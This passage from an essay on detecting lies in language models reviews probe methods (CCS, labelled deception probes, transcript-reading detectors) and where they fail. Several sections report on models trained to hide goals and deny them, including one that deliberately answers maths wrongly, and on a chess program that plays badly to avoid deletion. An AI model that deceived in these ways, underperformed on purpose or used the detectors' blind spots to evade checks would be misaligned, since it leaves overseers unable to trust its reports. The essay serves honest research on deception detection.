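| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
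| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the training can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "yes". For their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, but they also describe a way to choose between the two without labels.

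CCS worked fairly well. Across ten sets of questions and five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to encourage the models to keep answering wrongly. The accuracy of one model's outputs, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging for detecting lies, because the probe stayed accurate when the outputs got worse.

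But the loss only compares the probe's outputs with each other, much as an invariance test compares a system's answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that it has the same fault. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has more than ten words. Let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then the two terms of the loss are

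[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

A sum of squares can't be less than 0, so this probe has the lowest possible loss, and it answers every question with h. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a probe can reach the lowest possible loss with any of them, just as any set of fixed answers passes an invariance test.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1, using a slightly corrected loss that treats "yes" and "no" alike. It shows that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers with exactly the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the new probe replaces p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

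These theorems show that a low loss doesn't establish that a probe has found truth. They don't show that training will find a useless feature. A linear probe can only use features that the activations encode in a suitable way, and Burns and colleagues evidently found something related to truth. Which feature the probe finds depends on things other than the loss, such as the prompt and how prominent each feature is in the activations.

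### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tried to make probes find the wrong feature. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With the original prompts, CCS usually separated positive reviews from negative ones. With the added words, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. They trained the probe 50 times from different starting points, and many of these probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

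Real questions don't end in random words, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was again randomly positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting whether the review itself was positive or negative. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-trained model, gave a similar result, although it was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

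In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general views but not her answer to any particular question. The task was to sort encyclopedia entries by topic. For entries about companies, almost half the CCS probes learned Alice's opinion.

Consistency may have contributed little even to CCS's successes. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of data varies most, without using whether "yes" and "no" add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues cite a finding that this method was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments.

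The Alice case is a small-scale version of the problem with the vault and the faked video. A model that advises patients may represent both what patients think about the drug and what the trial found. Both are perfectly consistent yes/no features, so a probe chosen for consistency could pick up either. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods that don't use labels to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from what a character it simulates would think.

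### Adding labels

Most later detectors use labels. A labelled probe that learned to detect "Banana" would get half of the reviews wrong, and the researcher would notice. But labels only rule out features that don't match truth in the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier truth probes that misclassified the negations of statements they had been trained on. Such a probe might correctly classify "the trial found liver damage" as true but misclassify "the trial did not find liver damage". According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), later work found it more robust to use two directions in the activations, one for truth and one for polarity (whether the statement affirms or denies something).

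Other researchers label examples by the model's intention instead of by whether the statement is true. Natarajan and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the start of a fact, such as "The blue whale is the". They trained a probe to identify which instruction the model had received. Because the sentence was unfinished, the probe couldn't learn from whether the full statement was true.

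They trained 2,000 of these probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the words that the probe read. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other factors explained more than 3%. They then compared probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
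| Best probe for each set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

On MASK's questions about known facts, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organizations should decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe designed to detect it.

The last row of the table overstates what a tester could achieve, because the winner was chosen after the results were known. The paper's tests on artificial data suggest that matching can also work in advance if the tester knows the type of deception. A tester facing system C usually wouldn't know the type. She doesn't know whether C is lying, and nobody is telling C to be deceptive when it answers.

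EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, also found that lie-detecting probes generalize poorly. Each of the five linear probes it examined did very well in some settings but gave lies lower deception scores than honest answers in at least one other.

### The same denial from two models

*Telling FIBS*, from October 2026, tries to solve this with more data and larger probes. Its training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. The falsehoods contradict either something established in the transcript, such as the result a tool returned, or a fact so well known that any competent model would know it. The researchers can therefore label a transcript without having to determine what a particular model believes. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", which the assistant answers "Yes" or "No", truthfully or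 falsely.

The largest of the four types of probe is a small neural network that reads six layers of the model and every word of the last exchange. To score an answer, the researchers ask "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the model's reply once as "Yes" and once as "No", and take the difference between the probe's two scores.

They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could detect from the text. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' earlier study, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In one comparison, two of the models denied having a goal that only one of them had, so comparing their denials could not show which one was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

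The results varied a lot between models:

| What the model secretly does | Probe's AUROC | Lies caught with 2% false alarms | Self-report AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends a fictional company to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 94% | 0.99 |
| Deflects requests that would increase animal suffering | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 |
| Answers maths questions wrongly in English | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 |

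For the self-report column, the researchers used no probe. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". A lying model may still answer "Yes" while giving "No" a higher probability than an honest model would. Across all eight models, the median AUROC was 0.91 for both methods, so reading the activations added little here. It might add more with a model trained to defend its lies when asked.

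The new probe improved on the one Cooney and colleagues built. They trained theirs on a model's answers about which country famous cities are in, using its activations when it said whether it had just lied. On the seven models the studies share, Cooney's probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, against 0.94 for the new probe in a similar comparison. The studies also differ in other ways, including their training data and the honest answers they used for comparison.

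We can put the catch rates into the earlier example, where an invariance test left a 6.7% chance that a system was a liar of some kind. Suppose that a probe wrongly flags 2% of honest systems:

| Share of liars the probe catches | Chance of a liar if flagged | Chance of a liar if cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 94% | 77% | 0.4% |
| 40% (the median for the eight models) | 59% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 15% | 6.5% |

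A good probe would thus reduce the chance that a consistent system is lying, which another invariance test couldn't do. But the calculation counts honestly mistaken systems as honest, and depends on the probe clearing them as often as it clears truthful ones. The hidden-goal experiments don't test that assumption, because their honest models were truthfully denying hidden goals. The tester needs a comparison between lies and sincere falsehoods. The experiments with fake documents supply part of it, since ordinary truth probes usually scored the implanted claims as true, but those experiments used different probes and models.

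The model that promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, recommends it to enterprise customers and behaves normally with free users. It tells both groups that it has no hidden goal, so the denial would pass an invariance test. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model's free-tier persona may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal. Its denial would then be a sincere mistake if the question is about the model as a whole, but true if the question is only about the current conversation. Either way, a tester who posed only as a free user would have missed the lie to enterprise customers.

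The maths model's results are harder to interpret. The probe caught 5% of its lies, but its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the previous exchange showed the model getting a maths question wrong in English. The researchers take this as evidence that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal until it sees an example. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, caught only 6% of the lies.

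But the test only included denials where the model's reasoning revealed the goal. This model would write in its reasoning that it was trained to do badly in English, then deny this to the user. That looks like a lie, and the probe may have missed it. The researchers suggest that the probe might have failed because the model described its goal as something it was trained to do. A tester who explains a miss by saying the model didn't believe it had the goal needs evidence from outside the activations.

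### Probing the censored models

*Telling FIBS* also applied its probes to newer Chinese models, using the 90 politically sensitive questions from Casademunt and colleagues. With the follow-up question, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters. On the smallest model, with 2 billion, the range was 0.61 to 0.80. None of the probes had been trained on these questions, so they seem to have learned something that also applies to quite different kinds of lies.

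To label the answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that each one contained a falsehood. The researchers counted answers above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as honest. They left out the rest, which were 81–92% of each model's answers, so the test covers only the clearest cases. The honest answers came from at most 22 questions per model, and as few as two for some models, so a probe could get some of its score by detecting the subject of a question instead of deception.

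Haiku's labels depended on truth, so a model that sincerely accepted the party's account would get the same label. The high scores are some evidence that these models didn't accept it, since a probe that detects disbelief should have given sincere falsehoods low deception scores. But this inference uses the probe to determine what the models believed, so the result is less useful for checking the probe.

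### Detectors that read the conversation

A model might also learn to report its own lies without anyone reading its activations. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from open-weight models in 12 settings for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. In one setting, a chess program that faced deletion for playing too well chose a bad move. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and say whether the assistant had lied.

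AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies in the training data. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking an untrained model. Larger models often did better without training, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.98–0.99 with prompting alone.

One possible reason for the failure is that models can't observe how they reach their own answers. In another setting, a star marked one option in a multiple-choice question, and the models often chose that option and justified it with facts about the subject. If the part of the model that writes the explanation can't access the star's effect, the explanation is false but there is no hidden knowledge for a detector to find. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that some of the labelled lies were reflexes, and that pressure may have changed what the models believed.

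Their labels would miss system C. As in MASK, an answer under pressure counts as a possible lie only if it conflicts with the neutral answer, and C's answers never conflict. GPT-5 then checked the possible lies and changed about a quarter of the labels, but this only removed borderline cases and didn't add any consistent lies.

Other datasets have the same gap. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the Liars' Bench dataset counts a reply as a lie if researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. C never gets the statement about liver damage right, so its reply doesn't meet that condition. When Cooney and colleagues trained their probe, they likewise kept only questions the model answered correctly under a harmless prompt.

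A detector can also appear to detect what another model believes when it is only using its own knowledge. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always got right in five attempts and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. Three other models judged which replies were lies, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. The replies were identical, so the judges must have used the questions. Whether a judge could answer a question itself predicted whether Gemma could, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

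When models have been given much the same text, this is a sensible way to guess. But if the judge was given the full trial report, it will probably treat the mistaken system as if it had the report too, and label its sincere denial a lie.

### How do researchers know which answers are lies?

To show that a probe can distinguish lies from mistakes, a tester needs labeled examples of each. To label them, she has to know what the model believed, which is what the probe is supposed to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that this problem is the main obstacle to progress. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to get some outcome, but it makes the same argument about statements that a model knows to be false.

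Asking a model again in a neutral setting doesn't settle whether it lied, because a change of setting can change what it believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim. They had less trouble when they had told it to pretend to be Qwen. Gemini's claim in the first case may be sincere, even though it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere. If a model keeps up a lie throughout a conversation, questioning it there won't reveal its belief either, so the researcher has to extrapolate from other conversations.

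Role-play adds another complication. Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, and it described the agent's posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. MASK would count the agent's reassurances as lies, but the model was probably writing fiction.

One reply is to use only cases where the evidence of belief is strong, as *Telling FIBS* does for most of its training data. If a tool has just returned an error and the model tells the user that the booking succeeded, we can think it had the right information without needing a theory of belief. Written reasoning can provide similar evidence when the model states its plan to deceive. But a probe trained on these cases may only detect similar lies, such as those that contradict the conversation or that the model plans in words. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts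 that a detector might generalize from simple cases to strategic ones, but points out that nobody could confirm this without reliable examples of the strategic kind.

The hidden-goal models are a partial answer to this, because researchers know what they trained those models to do. The probe caught many of the models' lies even though none of those lies were in its training set. This makes the circularity less worrying, although the maths model shows that researchers can know what a model was rewarded for without knowing what it believes in a given conversation.

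Researchers can also study what models do. If an agent's actions contradict its claims, as when the lying system buys liver medicine, researchers have a reason to treat one of two conflicting internal states as its belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* favours this approach but warns that behaviour outside the laboratory can be even harder to label.

A model's lies may also have nothing in common inside the model. The paper gives the example of a model that is a table of stored answers. Some of the answers could be lies by our standards, but a probe trained on a few of them would not help detect the others. A real model can't work entirely like this, because the table would be impossibly large. But training could still teach a model one stock denial about one drug, and a probe trained on other lies might not detect it.

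### Is the test still free of beliefs?

A tester could try to define honesty without referring to the model's beliefs, as a good score on a particular probe. But she would then have to explain why she chose that probe over one that detects something unrelated, and she couldn't justify the choice by appealing to consistency.

She could choose the probe by how well it separates true statements from false ones. Training it this way requires facts about topics like Paris and blue whales, but none about what the model believes. But a low score on "the trial found no liver damage" is evidence of a lie only if the model believes most of the statements she labelled true, and if the probe responds to the same thing in statements about the drug as it did in training. If she instead trains the probe on falsehoods that contradict a tool's result, she has to assume that the model believes its tools. Both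 assumptions about belief are reasonable for a capable model, but they mean that a test with this anchor is no longer belief-free.

She can use a probe without a complete theory of machine belief, as long as she is fairly sure what the model believes in some clear cases and has evidence that the probe also works in unclear ones. The probe might then let her distinguish a lying system from a mistaken one, which she can't do by scoring their answers when the answers are identical. She also needs access to the model's activations. If the drug company keeps its model private, she has to request that access from the same company that rewarded the denials.
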